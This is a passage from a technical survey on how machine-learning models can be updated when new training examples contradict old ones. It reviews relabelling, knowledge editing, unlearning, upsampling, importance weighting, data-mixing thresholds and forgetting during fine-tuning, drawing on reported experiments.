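Relabelling would also make errors less harmful. Suppose a filter and a relabeller each make the right decision on 95% of the old traffic queries. Both leave about 495 outdated labels in the data. After deletion, these far outnumber the 50 correct labels, but after relabelling they are a small minority, because there are about 9,450 correct labels.

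Relabelling produces a worse ratio of good to bad labels when few of the candidate queries really change. In the update that adds an argument, a relabeller that wrongly added the argument to 5% of nearby unchanged queries would create about 1,050 bad labels, compared with about 510 good ones. Good labels would outnumber bad ones only if the error rate on unchanged queries were below about 2.4%. One precaution would be to let the relabeller change a label only when a separate classifier has also flagged the query.

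A language model that misreads a guideline is likely to make the same mistake on every similar query, and Krestnikov's models failed to filter out consistent errors. Checking a few relabelled examples of each type of query would probably catch more of these errors than checking a random sample, in which the common types dominate.

The ad-screening study by Ji and colleagues provides some direct evidence. Their full system, which replaced outdated labels with language models' verdicts, outperformed fine-tuning that kept those labels. Other parts of the system may have contributed to the gain, and a verdict on an ad is simpler than a full command with arguments.

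### When the old answer is already in the weights

Fine-tuning without the old data keeps contradictory examples out of the new training set, but the model has already learned from them. Nguyen, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Conflict-Resolving and Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Generalized Knowledge Editing with Multiple Updates*, measured how often a model still gives the old answer after training on a new one. They fine-tuned the language model Qwen-3-4B with LoRA on CounterFact, a benchmark that replaces true statements with invented ones. On the prompts used for training, all the methods they compared produced the new answer about 97% of the time. On paraphrases of those prompts, the LoRA model gave the new answer only 25.3% of the time and the old one 9.8% of the time.

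About 65% of the paraphrases therefore got neither the old answer nor the new one. Most of the failures occurred because the model had tied the new fact too closely to the wording of its training prompt, and removing the old answer would not fix that.

Ordinary fine-tuning raises the probability of the new answer but does not directly target the old one. Nguyen and colleagues found that the old answer could stay quite probable throughout training, and they attribute this to its similarity to the new answer: a change that favours one partly favours the other. Their method, CoRSA, works on the margin between them:

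$$m(\phi) = \log p_\phi(y^+ \mid x) - \log p_\phi(y^- \mid x)$$

Here $\phi$ denotes the LoRA weights, $x$ the question, $y^+$ the new answer and $y^-$ the old one. The model prefers the new answer when the margin is positive. CoRSA widens the margin by adding direct preference optimisation (DPO), a loss that falls as the model favours one given answer more strongly over another. It also uses sharpness-aware minimisation, which trains towards weights that can change slightly with little effect on the loss.

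Both parts of the method are meant to protect the update from later ones. If the margin is $\gamma$ after training and a later update moves the weights by $\Delta$, the new answer stays ahead as long as

$$\gamma > -\langle \nabla m(\phi^\star), \Delta \rangle + \frac{\kappa}{2}\lVert \Delta \rVert^2$$

The first term on the right is large when the later update pushes directly against the margin. The second term grows with the size of that update and with $\kappa$, a bound on how sharply the margin curves around the trained weights $\phi^\star$. DPO increases $\gamma$, and sharpness-aware minimisation is meant to reduce $\kappa$.

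With CoRSA, outdated answers on CounterFact paraphrases fell from 9.8% to 1.3%, and new answers rose from 25.3% to 39.7%. That 14.4-point rise is larger than the 9.8% of answers that had been outdated, so the method must also have helped the new facts to generalise. The model scored 70.8% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 71.7% before the update and 70.5% with plain LoRA.

Old answers can also return after an update seems to have replaced them. When Nguyen and colleagues continued training the same LoRA weights on a second set of facts, outdated answers to the first set reappeared in 17.1% of cases with plain LoRA and 7.7% with CoRSA. A test run straight after an update can therefore miss old answers that return later.

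### Unlearning the old answer

Another approach is to remove the old answer before teaching the new one. *Forgetting before Learning* (2023) trains the model on the old facts, subtracts a multiple of the resulting weight change from the original weights, and then trains on the new facts. The multiple ranged from 0.1 to 3 across its experiments, so the right amount of forgetting evidently depends on the model and the form of training.

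Nguyen and colleagues tested this subtraction on Qwen-3-4B. It reduced outdated answers on CounterFact only from 9.8% to 7.1%, and it lowered the MMLU score to 58.3%. The MMLU loss was much smaller on Llama-3.1-8B, where the score fell from 70.3% to 66.9%. The subtraction seems to remove useful knowledge along with the old fact, as one would expect if the same weights encode both.

*Surgical Knowledge Rewrite in Compact LLMs* (2025) proposes a gentler first stage. It trains the small model Phi-3-mini to respond that it is not sure when asked about the old fact, and makes this change permanent. A second stage then teaches the new answer to the model, which should no longer favour the old one.

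In *CoME*, Jung, Seo and colleagues (2025) remove the old answer and insert the new one in the same step. They build on model-editing methods, which calculate a change to selected weights instead of training the whole model. For each fact, they compute one internal adjustment that would produce the new answer and another that would produce the old. They subtract the second from the first, except for the component the two share, because it probably carries general language ability. They also limit the subtraction to the 20% of values where it is largest.

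After 10,000 CounterFact edits, removing the old answer improved the success rate on paraphrases by only 1 to 4 points over the same editing methods without this step. It also reduced success on neighbouring facts that should have stayed the same by 0.5 to 2 points.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Resolving Editing-Unlearning Conflicts*, help explain why it is hard to teach a model a new answer while removing an old one. Learning the new answer means raising the probability of one text, while unlearning the old one means lowering the probability of another. When the texts are very similar, as they are when both answer the same question, the two goals tend to push shared weights in opposite directions. They prove that this happens once the two datasets are similar enough, and they observed it in most steps of a training run that combined both goals. CoRSA handles a related conflict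 between its own two losses by removing from each gradient (the direction in which a loss would move the weights) the part that opposes the other.

### Revised definitions in image recognition

In an image recognition test, Lamaakal and colleagues changed the definitions of visual categories, for example by splitting "vehicle" into cars and trucks or by changing which features decide a bird's category. They gave each method four newly labelled images per changed concept and scored it separately on learning the change, keeping the rest and dropping the old answer. The table shows the results in percent.

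| Method | Accuracy on changed images | Accuracy on unchanged images | Obsolete predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 51.6 | 94.2 | 41.8 |
| Full fine-tuning | 84.7 | 80.1 | 13.6 |
| LoRA | 83.6 | 84.9 | 14.8 |
| Replay | 78.4 | 91.0 | 21.9 |
| SemReWrite | 88.9 | 93.4 | 7.9 |
| SemReWrite without erasing | 84.5 | 93.2 | 18.9 |
| SemReWrite without targeting | 87.7 | 82.2 | 10.8 |

Replay protected unchanged images much better than fine-tuning did, but it left more obsolete predictions, as would be expected if some of the replayed images still carried outdated labels. Methods that limit forgetting by keeping the model close to its old weights or outputs showed the same pattern, with obsolete predictions of about 25% to 27%. These methods have no way to distinguish old behaviour worth keeping from behaviour that the update should replace.

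SemReWrite, the researchers' own method, is meant to make that distinction for each image. It compares the old and new written definitions, combines the result with a small classifier trained on the new images, and produces a number $a(x)$ between 0 and 1. This number controls how much a low-rank change alters the model's internal representation of the image. A second component, the erasing loss, directly lowers the probability of the old label on new examples that contradict it.

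With targeting removed, the model still learned the change but lost 11 points on unchanged images. With the erasing loss removed instead, performance on unchanged images barely fell, but obsolete predictions more than doubled. Deciding where to apply a change and suppressing the old answer therefore appear to be separate tasks that need separate methods.

The study defines changed images as those whose correct label is different after the revision, so the old model should get almost none of them right. It got 51.6% right, whereas the old parser in the voice-assistant experiment got none. The changed group may therefore be less cleanly separated than the definition implies, and the differences between methods are more informative than the absolute scores.

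### Can contradictory facts damage unrelated ones?

Contradiction and forgetting are different causes of failure, but Clemente, Ben Houidi and colleagues (2025), in *In Praise of Stubbornness*, found signs that contradiction can make forgetting worse. They taught GPT-2 small 2,000 facts and then fine-tuned it on 1,000 new ones that contradicted nothing. Its accuracy on the original 2,000 stayed at about 93%. When they next fine-tuned it on facts that contradicted the 1,000 new ones, accuracy on the original 2,000 fell to 18%, even though the contradictions did not involve those facts.

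The number of contradictory facts made little difference. Accuracy on the unrelated facts was 24% after 100 contradictions and 11% after ten. This suggests that the training procedure caused some of the damage. Training continued until the model had learned the new answers, which took twice as many passes for contradictory facts as for new ones. But longer training cannot explain all of the damage, because contradictory facts also did far more damage than new ones under LoRA, where both kinds of update used the same settings.

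Updating fewer weights helped only with the smallest sets of contradictory facts. When Clemente and colleagues trained just the 8,000 neurons most relevant to the new facts, accuracy on unrelated facts was 60% after ten contradictions but 20% after 1,000.

Tests by Nguyen and colleagues suggest a much milder effect in newer models. The tests also used contradictory facts from CounterFact, but plain LoRA lowered MMLU by only about one point. However, MMLU covers knowledge that appeared many times in pretraining, while the GPT-2 experiment tracked isolated facts that the model had only just learned. Recently added facts may be the most vulnerable, which would matter to a team that updates a model repeatedly.

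Clemente and colleagues also showed that a simple classifier can detect a contradiction before any training. The classifier used the model's internal activity and gradients to sort facts into familiar, new and contradictory, with 94.7% accuracy for the pretrained model and 99.5% for a model fine-tuned on the familiar facts. A team could use such a check to separate new examples that add to what the model knows from those that replace part of it. The test was easy, though, because the new facts were about invented people, such as Sylvan Myrthil, whose names alone could mark the facts as new.

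## Does showing the new examples more often, or earlier, help?

Upsampling is the obvious remedy when old labels outnumber new ones: repeat the new examples until they are in the majority. A model that can't tell the changed inputs apart reproduces the proportions of their labels. With $w$ copies of each of $n$ new examples against $m$ contradictory old ones, it therefore gives the new answer the probability

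$$p = \frac{wn}{wn+m}$$

The new answer becomes more likely than the old one once $w$ exceeds $m/n$. In the arrival-time update, 1,569 examples contradict the 50 new ones, so the ratio is 31.4. The new answer has a probability of 49.7% with 31 copies of each new example and 50.5% with 32, so 32 copies should be enough.

Gaddy and colleagues tried upsampling on all five updates. The table shows the number of copies the formula gives and the accuracy they measured on changed inputs.

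| Update | Copies needed for a majority | Direct mixing | Upsampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several old labels to one new command | 3 | 13.0% | 13.4% |
| New argument | 10 | 1.8% | 2.8% |
| New command from unsupported queries | 32 | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| New command and new argument labels | 70 | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| Traffic split from road conditions | 198 | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The paper does not give the number of copies, so the traffic update may have had too few. Too few copies can hardly explain the first row, where three would have been enough. The stated aim of the upsampling was to make up for the difference in size between the two datasets. Balancing them fully would have taken about 350 copies, and the formula would then give the new answer a probability of at least 64% in every update.

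### Why the extra copies did not outvote the old examples

The most likely explanation is that the formula's assumption is false. A parser with 100 million parameters can tell almost any two queries apart, so it can learn the new label for the 50 new queries, as if they were exceptions, and the old label for the 1,569 others. Repetition then increases its confidence on 50 queries that it already gets right. An unseen question about arrival times will usually closely resemble more old queries than new ones, so the parser gives it the old label.

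The length of training supports this. Even under direct mixing, the parser was trained on each new example about 720 times, which is plenty for memorising 50 queries. Once it has memorised them, further copies have little effect, because the loss gradient at the model's output is proportional to $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the model already gives the correct label. At $p = 0.999$, 32 copies of an example together produce only as much gradient as one example at $p = 0.968$.

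This explanation also fits the earlier sign that the parser follows the most similar training queries. Adding distinct examples, which did raise accuracy, gives the parser closer matches for some unseen queries, while repeating an example does not. Gaddy and colleagues did not test this directly by comparing four copies of 50 new examples with 200 distinct ones. They also do not report accuracy on the training examples, so memorisation remains an inference.

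### Evidence from weighted training

Multiplying an example's loss by 32 adds as much to the total loss as including 32 copies of it. This is called importance weighting, and it has been studied much more than upsampling in model updates. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained a network to tell cats from dogs, using 5,000 images of each, and gave one class up to 256 times the weight of the other. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the network labelled as dogs. After enough training, up to 1,000 passes over the data, most of the weights they tried made no visible difference.

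On average, 82% of the differently weighted networks gave a test image the same label, compared with 78% of networks that differed only in their random initialization. The 82% figure comes from majority votes over nine runs, which makes agreement more likely, but a weight of 256 might still have been expected to cause more disagreement.

Weights matter when a model can't fit all its training data, because they affect which examples it gets wrong. A network that fits every example has no training errors for the weights to shift. Byrd and Lipton also flipped 5% of the labels in each class, so that similar images had conflicting labels, which is closer to the situation in an update. The network could still fit them all, and weighting still had little effect.

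The theory behind these results starts with linear classifiers. If a straight boundary can separate two classes, long training with the usual loss moves the boundary towards the position that leaves the widest gap to the nearest points on either side. Duplicating a point doesn't change that position, because the copy is in the same place as the original. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (Wang, Chatterji and colleagues, 2021) uses this argument to explain why whole-number weights have no lasting effect. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) gives a formal account that also covers non-linear networks. A small replication, *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), found the same fading effect.

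Wang and colleagues trace the problem to the shape of the loss. Let $z$ be the margin by which a model favours the correct label. For a well-fitted example, the usual loss is close to $e^{-z}$, and a weight of $w$ changes it to

$$w\,e^{-z} = e^{-(z-\ln w)}$$

A weight of 32 therefore has the same effect as lowering the margin by $\ln 32$, or about 3.5. Margins keep growing during training, so this fixed amount matters less over time. If the loss falls more slowly, for example as $1/z$, an example with a weight of 32 needs 32 times the margin to reach the same loss as an ordinary one, however long training lasts. With a loss of this kind, Wang and colleagues improved test accuracy by up to 9% over weighted training with the usual loss. According to their theory, if one class is ten times as common as the other, the rarer one should get a weight of about 1,000.

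This was not tested on an update. Larger margins around the new examples might help the new behaviour spread to similar queries, but could also spread it to nearby inputs that the model should handle as before.

Byrd and Lipton found two simpler ways to make the balance of the data affect the trained model. L2 regularisation, which penalises large weights inside the network, restored part of the effect of importance weighting because it stops the margins from growing indefinitely. The amount restored depends on the strength of the penalty, so it is hard to choose an importance weight on principle. Removing examples from one class had a clear effect without any penalty. The equivalent when updating a model is to delete old examples that contradict the new ones, which taught the parser far more of the change than upsampling did.

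Stopping training early is another option, and it limits how far the 2020 result applies. When Byrd and Lipton fine-tuned BERT to recognise paraphrases, its predictions under the most extreme weights took more than 100 passes through the data to settle, but developers usually fine-tune BERT for three or four. A model trained for only a few passes may therefore still respond to upsampling, whereas the parser was trained for about 720. This could partly explain why 32 copies helped with some voice commands in the experiments by Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, although the old labels there were also still correct.

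### Copies or larger weights?

Copying examples and weighting them give the same total loss, but their effects differ within the small random batches used in training. In the arrival-time update, a batch of 512 would contain none of the 50 changed examples about half the time. If each had a weight of 32, the model would get no push towards the new behaviour from one batch and a very strong push from the next. With 32 copies of each instead, an average batch would contain about 22 copies.

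Li, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Upsample or Upweight?*, proved that copies give steadier updates and tested the consequences on machine translation. One of their models learned to translate English into Czech from 56 million sentence pairs and into Romanian from 600,000. They controlled the mixture with a temperature $\tau$, which sets the probability of drawing from dataset $i$, of size $|D_i|$:

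$$p_i = \frac{|D_i|^{1/\tau}}{\sum_j |D_j|^{1/\tau}}$$

A temperature of 1 keeps the natural proportions, with Romanian making up about 1% of the data, while a temperature of 5 raises its share to about 29%. Upsampling reduced the variance in update size from 2.25 to 0.62, and the model learned Romanian faster than it did with equivalent weights, though both methods reached the same loss given enough training. *Exploring Deep Neural Networks via Layer-Peeled Model* (2021) also cites lower update variance as a reason why repetition trains more stably than weighting.

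When Li and colleagues paired Romanian with French at temperatures of 3 and 5, the model learned faster but began to overfit the Romanian sentences before it had finished learning French. They therefore upsampled heavily in the first half of training and returned to natural proportions in the second. In a test with eight languages, this raised scores for the languages with the least data by 3.1 BLEU points compared with using natural proportions throughout, and lowered scores for the languages with the most data by only 0.2. BLEU measures overlap with human translations on a scale from 0 to 100.

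This schedule is poorly suited to an update where the old examples contradict the new ones. Czech sentence pairs don't contradict Romanian ones, so returning to natural proportions does little harm. In the traffic update, the same return would mean ending training on a dataset with almost 200 old labels for every new one.

### Five hundred richer labels among 145,000 plain ones

*Learning with Different Amounts of Annotation* (Zhang, Gong and Choi, 2021) tested the opposite order, with the small dataset last. The task was natural language inference, which means judging whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. People often disagree on this, and the aim was to predict how their judgements would divide. When a sentence described a woman on a bench wearing headphones, three of five annotators judged that she was listening to music, but in a later round 93 of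 100 judged that the sentence left this open.

The experiment compared two ways of allocating 150,000 labels. One training set had 150,000 examples with a single label each. The other had 145,000 such examples and 500 examples with ten labels each, combined in three ways. The table gives the KL divergence between the predicted and human judgements, where lower is better, and the accuracy in predicting the majority view of 100 annotators.

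| Training | KL divergence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Single labels only | 0.572 | 57.8% |
| Both kinds mixed | 0.370 | 58.4% |
| Ten-label examples upsampled | 0.293 | 61.0% |
| Ten-label examples last | 0.216 | 64.6% |

Zhang and colleagues describe simple mixing as a failure at this ratio, which is fair for accuracy but not for KL divergence. Mixing raised accuracy by 0.6 points on 500 test examples, which is too small a gain to be meaningful. But it achieved more than half of the improvement in KL divergence that came from training on the richer examples last, and upsampling achieved almost four fifths.

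Upsampling probably worked better here than in the parser experiment because the old labels were less misleading. A single label doesn't show the disagreement about a sentence, but it is often the label most people would choose. The 145,000 plain examples therefore made the model overconfident without teaching it a consistently wrong answer.

The order mattered much less when the two kinds of example were closer in number. With a budget of 6,000 labels, the training set had 500 richer examples and only 1,000 plain ones. The KL divergence was 0.422 with mixing, 0.421 with upsampling and 0.414 with the richer examples last.

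Training on the richer examples last can also make the model agree less with the original labels. In a version with more single-label data, this order raised accuracy against the 100-annotator majority from 60.4% to 69.1% but lowered accuracy against the original labels from 67.0% to 64.6%. Some of that loss is intended, since the two sets of labels disagree on some sentences.

### A minimum share, even without contradictions

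A model can also fail to learn a small dataset even when no other training data contradicts it. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) mixed biographies of invented people into ordinary web text and trained language models on the result. Each biography gave five facts, such as a birth date and an employer, and its wording varied between appearances. They scored each model by the share of facts it could complete correctly.

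A model with 70 million parameters learned almost nothing about 320,000 people when their biographies made up 25% of the data or less. Its accuracy began to climb above 30%. Accuracy rose more sharply for a model with 410 million parameters and four times as many biographies, from almost zero at 30% to about 80% at 40%.

Longer training did not make up for a low share. At a 20% share, Gu and colleagues trained the smaller model on each biography about 3,000 times, and its accuracy was still near zero. The training needed to reach a given accuracy grew roughly in proportion as the share fell to 40%, but below that it grew exponentially or faster.

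They explain the threshold by the limited capacity of the model, which has to be divided between the biographies and everything else. A model that minimises its total loss spends capacity where it saves the most. If each fact appears too rarely, the same capacity saves more loss on web text, and the model learns hardly any of the facts. The frequency that a fact needs falls as the model grows:

$$f_{\text{thres}} \sim \frac{1}{M^{\alpha+1}}$$

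Here $M$ is the model's capacity, which is roughly proportional to its number of parameters, and $\alpha$ describes how quickly the loss on web text falls with size. Measurements of $\alpha$ predicted an exponent of 1.28, and the observed thresholds gave 1.15. With the observed exponent, a model ten times as large can learn facts that are about 14 times rarer. A test on a small model can therefore underestimate what a larger one would learn from the same mixture.

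These thresholds are not a minimum share for updates in general. The 320,000 biographies contain 1.6 million unrelated facts, which would fill much of a small model's capacity, whereas 50 examples of a new voice command need very little of it. Lack of capacity probably didn't cause the parser's failure, since it had 100 million parameters for about 35,000 short queries and learned the new command quite well once the contradictory examples were removed. The thresholds are more relevant to a team adding thousands of separate facts to a small model.

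Such a team may do better with fewer facts. When biographies of 1.28 million people made up too small a share of the data for the 410-million-parameter model to learn them, accuracy was near zero. Keeping a random quarter of the biographies raised it to 23.5%, and keeping 56% raised it to 39.8%. At 62.5%, each biography again appeared too rarely, and accuracy fell back to near zero.

Gu and colleagues found the same benefit when they continued training an existing model on real biographies from Wikipedia. With biographies at 10% of the data, discarding half of them quadrupled the number of facts the model learned. Adding condensed versions, with only the name, birth date and occupation, increased the number up to twentyfold. Raising the biographies' share to 20% instead caused forgetting. After 20 billion tokens, the loss on general text had risen so far that they stopped the run, and the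 model had still learned little about the people.

Repetition helped here but not with the parser, probably because the two tasks require different kinds of learning. A model can't work out an invented person's birth date from other people's biographies, so it must memorise the date, and more exposures help with that. To learn a new voice command, the parser must handle requests it has never seen, so it needs varied examples.

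Repeating the same text also helps only up to a point. Developers of large language models generally repeat their best pretraining documents only a handful of times, because further copies add little. A small specialised dataset can be repeated more often when it is spread thinly through general text. A model fine-tuned on such a dataset alone can begin to overfit after about five passes, but when the data is mixed into pretraining, the model may see it dozens of times before its performance on unseen text suffers.

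### Putting the new examples in earlier

The new data can also enter training at different times. Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026), in *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, tested whether a model keeps a new ability longer if some of the data was included in pretraining. They pretrained a 135-million-parameter model on about 10 billion tokens of web text. In some runs, they also mixed in part or all of a specialised dataset, such as written music, for one pass at most. They then trained the model on the specialised dataset, fine-tuned it on something unrelated, such as chemistry, and measured how much of the earlier ability it had lost.

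When the second stage continued until the model stopped improving, this early exposure made almost no difference to its performance on music at the end of that stage. The benefit appeared only after the chemistry stage, when models with more early exposure had lost less of that performance.

Part of that benefit could have come from training on more music in total. Feng and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment in which every model trained on the music data exactly once and only the timing varied. Saving all of it for the second stage gave the best performance immediately afterwards. Moving some of it into pretraining made performance at that point worse, but left the model better at music after the chemistry stage. Keeping new data for the end therefore suits a team that plans no further training, while a team that expects a series of updates may gain from using some of it earlier.

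The proposed explanation comes from a simplified model, a two-layer linear network, which learns the strongest patterns in its data first and may never learn the weakest. Training on web text alone does not push the network to develop features that only music needs. Later training on music then has to alter features shared with other tasks, and fine-tuning on chemistry alters them again. If pretraining includes a little music, the network can develop separate features for it. Chemistry data does not activate these features, so fine-tuning on chemistry leaves them unchanged. This is proved for the linear network, but it is not known whether large language models store new abilities the same way.

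The better trade-off between keeping the old ability and learning the new one appeared in all four combinations of datasets and in a model with a billion parameters. In two of the combinations, the old ability was instruction-following. Feng and colleagues measured only loss, not performance on actual tasks.

Their datasets were also far larger than a typical update. The smallest in the timing experiments had 30 million tokens, or 0.3% of the pretraining data, whereas 1,000 examples of 200 tokens each total only 200,000 tokens. Shown once in a pretraining run of 200 billion tokens, these examples would be one millionth of the data and would probably have no lasting effect. Raising their share to 0.1% would mean repeating each example 1,000 times, which would seriously risk overfitting. It may make more sense to add a very small dataset near the end of pretraining, when fewer repeats are needed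 to make it a useful share of the remaining data.

Only teams that can repeat pretraining, or at least the last part of it from a saved checkpoint, can use early exposure. A team that has only downloaded a finished model cannot. A developer that regularly pretrains new models can save the examples from each update for the next run, but will still have to correct or remove the old data that contradict them. The web text in these experiments contained nothing that the music data were meant to replace, so the results are no evidence that early exposure would overcome contradictory old examples.

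## What does fine-tuning on the new examples do to everything else?

Fine-tuning on the new examples alone takes away the data that held the rest of the behaviour in place. Each training step changes the weights $\theta$ by

$$\Delta\theta = -\eta\,\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{new}}(\theta)$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{new}}$ is the gradient of the loss on the new examples. For a small step, the loss on any other input $x'$ changes by about

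$$\Delta\mathcal{L}(x') \approx -\eta\,\nabla\mathcal{L}(x')\cdot\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{new}}$$

A fine-tuning step on a new example also improves the answer to $x'$ if the gradients for the two examples point in similar directions, and makes it worse if they oppose each other. Ordinary fine-tuning never calculates the gradient for $x'$, so it has no mechanism for avoiding steps that make that answer worse.

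### Why similar inputs suffer most

The last layer of a classifier shows the effect most simply. The inner layers turn each input into a list of numbers, $h$, and the last layer multiplies $h$ by a weight matrix to get a score for each label. If a training step on a new example changes only this matrix, the scores $z$ of another input $x'$ shift by

$$\Delta z(x') = \eta\,(h\cdot h')\,(y-p)$$

Here $p$ is the set of probabilities the model assigns to the labels for the new example, $y$ has a 1 for the correct label and 0 for the others, and $h'$ belongs to the other input, $x'$. The formula does not include the correct label of $x'$. The scores for $x'$ move in the same direction as those for the new example, by an amount that depends on how much the network's representations of the two inputs overlap.

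Suppose the overlap $h\cdot h'$ between "Are roads icy?" and the construction query is 80% of the construction query's overlap with itself, and the figure for a request for directions is 5%. Training that raises the construction query's traffic score by 10 also raises the ice query's by 8 and the directions request's by 0.5, so the ice query may well end up with the traffic label. Training the inner layers can reduce the overlap between the construction and ice queries, but doing so lowers the loss only if the training set contains queries like the one about ice.

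The voice-assistant experiment fits this account, since fine-tuning badly harmed performance on unchanged inputs similar to the new examples and did no harm on clearly unaffected ones. But the contrast exaggerates the role of similarity, because only the clearly unaffected inputs still had their old data.

In language models, inputs can also be similar because they call for the same form of answer. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on chemistry questions with answers written by GPT-4o. Its score on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions about how to write a reply, fell from 74.3% to 35.3%, and its score on HumanEval, a programming test, fell from 65.8% to 54.8%. Its score on Winogrande, where the model only has to choose which of two nouns a sentence refers to, rose slightly. The training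 answers all taught the model one way of composing a reply, and it probably carried that over to requests that had little to do with chemistry.

### New facts can damage old ones before the model learns them

Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, studied forgetting when no fact contradicted another. They trained a language model with 44 million parameters on biographies of 64,000 invented people, each with six facts such as a birthplace and an employer. They then fine-tuned it on biographies of new people. They tested each person's facts in wordings the model had not seen for that person, so it could not score well just by memorising sentences.

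Performance on the original people collapsed within the first few hundred steps, when the model had learned hardly anything about the new ones. Adding more new people made the collapse worse. The model eventually learned about the new people, but this took much longer. Stopping early to limit forgetting could therefore leave a team with a model that has already done most of its forgetting and learned little about the new people.

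The sudden drop happens partly because the model began to give confident wrong answers about people it had not seen as soon as it learned facts about the people in its training data. Fine-tuning on new people has to undo this confidence first, and the large corrections disturb what the model has stored. When the researchers fine-tuned a model on people who had appeared only rarely in its original training, its accuracy on those people rose from about 50% to almost 70%, without the sudden drop.

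Zucchet and colleagues also found evidence that the damage occurs in the model's feed-forward layers, which act partly as a store of facts, rather than in its attention layers, which move information between words. The attention patterns hardly changed during fine-tuning. A tiny network with one hidden layer and no attention, trained to recall 8,192 arbitrary pairs, showed the same rapid loss when it was then trained on new pairs.

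Clemente and colleagues, by contrast, saw hardly any forgetting when they taught GPT-2 small new facts that contradicted nothing. Their model was larger and had far fewer recent facts to retain, while the smaller model held 384,000 facts of the same kind as the new ones. Spare capacity or the similarity between old and new facts could explain the difference, but neither experiment separates the two.

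### From 1 to 3,000 facts in a full-sized model

Pletenev, Marina and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter without Harming LLM?*, ran a similar test on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They wrote 21,036 questions from a public database and asked the model each one with ten different prompts. It never answered 14,373 of them correctly and always answered 2,732 correctly. They then used LoRA to teach it between 1 and 3,000 of the facts it had never got right. In some runs, they added one or ten paraphrases of each new question, or one or ten facts that the model already knew.

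The model learned at least 98% of the new facts when it trained on them alone. The table shows its MMLU score after training, in percent. The original model scored 67.7%.

| New facts | Alone | With 1 known fact each | With 10 known facts each | With 1 paraphrase each | With 10 paraphrases each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68.2 | 68.1 | 67.2 | 68.1 | 67.4 |
| 10 | 61.5 | 62.7 | 65.3 | 61.0 | 62.4 |
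| 50 | 66.0 | 67.5 | 65.8 | 67.0 | 66.8 |
| 100 | 66.3 | 66.9 | 65.9 | 67.5 | 65.9 |
| 500 | 64.9 | 65.5 | 55.4 | 65.3 | 56.6 |
| 3,000 | 57.9 | 62.3 | 55.4 | 60.5 | 44.1 |

Training on ten facts did more harm than training on 500 because the model began to give the same few answers to almost every question. The number of different answers across the whole test fell from about 48,000 to 23,000. One answer, the French town of Alençon, came up 9,393 times, whereas the original model's most frequent answer had come up 661 times. A larger set of facts has more varied answers, so no single one dominates. Pletenev and colleagues saw a similar dip at ten facts, with a partial recovery at 100, in a second model, Mistral 7B.

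Adding one extra example per fact usually helped a little, and helped clearly with 3,000 facts. Adding ten per fact did serious damage in the larger sets, whether the extra examples were known facts or paraphrases. Every run made ten passes over its data, so adding ten examples per fact meant eleven times as many training steps as adding none. The amount of training probably explains much of the damage, since the two kinds of example are very different but had similar effects at 500 facts.

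Pletenev and colleagues recommend mixing in known facts because this gave the best balance between answers that became more reliable and answers that became less reliable. But after training on 100 new facts alone, the model never gave the right answer to 314 questions it had always got right before, and adding ten known facts for each new one raised that number to 618. Known facts also lowered scores on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. After training on 3,000 new facts, the score fell from 38.2% to 29.4% with no additions, 25.7% with one known fact added for each new one, and 31.9% with one paraphrase added for each.

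Training also mostly removed the model's useful tendency to decline some questions. The original model declined to answer 15% of the questions, with replies such as "I couldn't find any information". After training on ten or more facts, it almost never did. Every training example paired a question with a short, definite answer, so the model learned to answer even when it lacked the information. An accuracy score alone would not show this change.

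### The form of the examples

A team can also reduce the amount of training it needs by choosing examples that teach efficiently. Zhao, Awasthi and Haghtalab (2025), in *From Style to Facts*, made almost 700 fine-tuned versions of Google's Gemini 1.5 models to find out which kinds of example work. They first trained one set of models to write in ten tones, such as sarcastic or formal, and another set to recall events from 259 Wikipedia articles. A separate model matched replies to the intended tone 96.3% of the time. The models trained on the articles correctly answered only 11% of the questions about those articles.

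Zhao and colleagues show that much of the gap between how well fine-tuning taught tone and how well it taught facts comes from the amount and type of information and the format of the training data. A tone is a single thing to learn, while the articles contain hundreds of facts, many of them numbers, which proved harder to learn than names or categories. The tone models were also trained on the same kind of exchange that the test used. When the researchers varied these conditions separately, question-and-answer pairs worked best on almost every test, and beat articles even when the test was to fill in a blank in an article. Facts about a persona that the model should adopt were no easier to learn than facts about the outside world.

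Models trained on questions and answers could often state a fact when asked directly but failed to use it as a step in solving a larger problem. Training on worked problems helped more with that. Accuracy also fell as the number of facts rose from 20 to 4,000, even with proportionally more training data. The study shows which format teaches best, but it did not measure what the models forgot, so we can't tell which format causes the least forgetting.

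Shenfeld and colleagues collected about 200,000 tokens of Wikipedia text on natural disasters in 2025. Qwen2.5-7B answered 9% of questions fully correctly after training on the articles, compared with 80% after training on questions and answers about them.

### Some examples never sink in

Fine-tuning can also fail to teach a model some of the examples it trains on. Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Supervised Fine-Tuning Fails to Learn*, fine-tuned several models on ten datasets until the loss stopped falling, then tested them on the same examples. They turned each example into a multiple-choice question, asked it five times, and counted the example as unlearned if the model never answered correctly. On average, the models had not learned 15.3% of the examples.

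Xue and colleagues trace these failures to five causes:

- The model lacks background knowledge that the example depends on.
- The example conflicts with something the model firmly believes from pretraining.
- Two examples in the new set contradict each other.
- Later examples overwrite earlier ones.
- The example is rare or complicated and needs more training.

The fourth cause is forgetting within the new set. Shuffling the examples and showing neglected ones more often raised accuracy by 1.2 to 1.5 points. Keeping contradictory examples in separate batches raised it by 2.5 to 2.9 points. Training on background texts before fine-tuning again produced the largest gains, 9 to 14 points on medical, legal and financial tests. Simply fine-tuning for longer helped much less.

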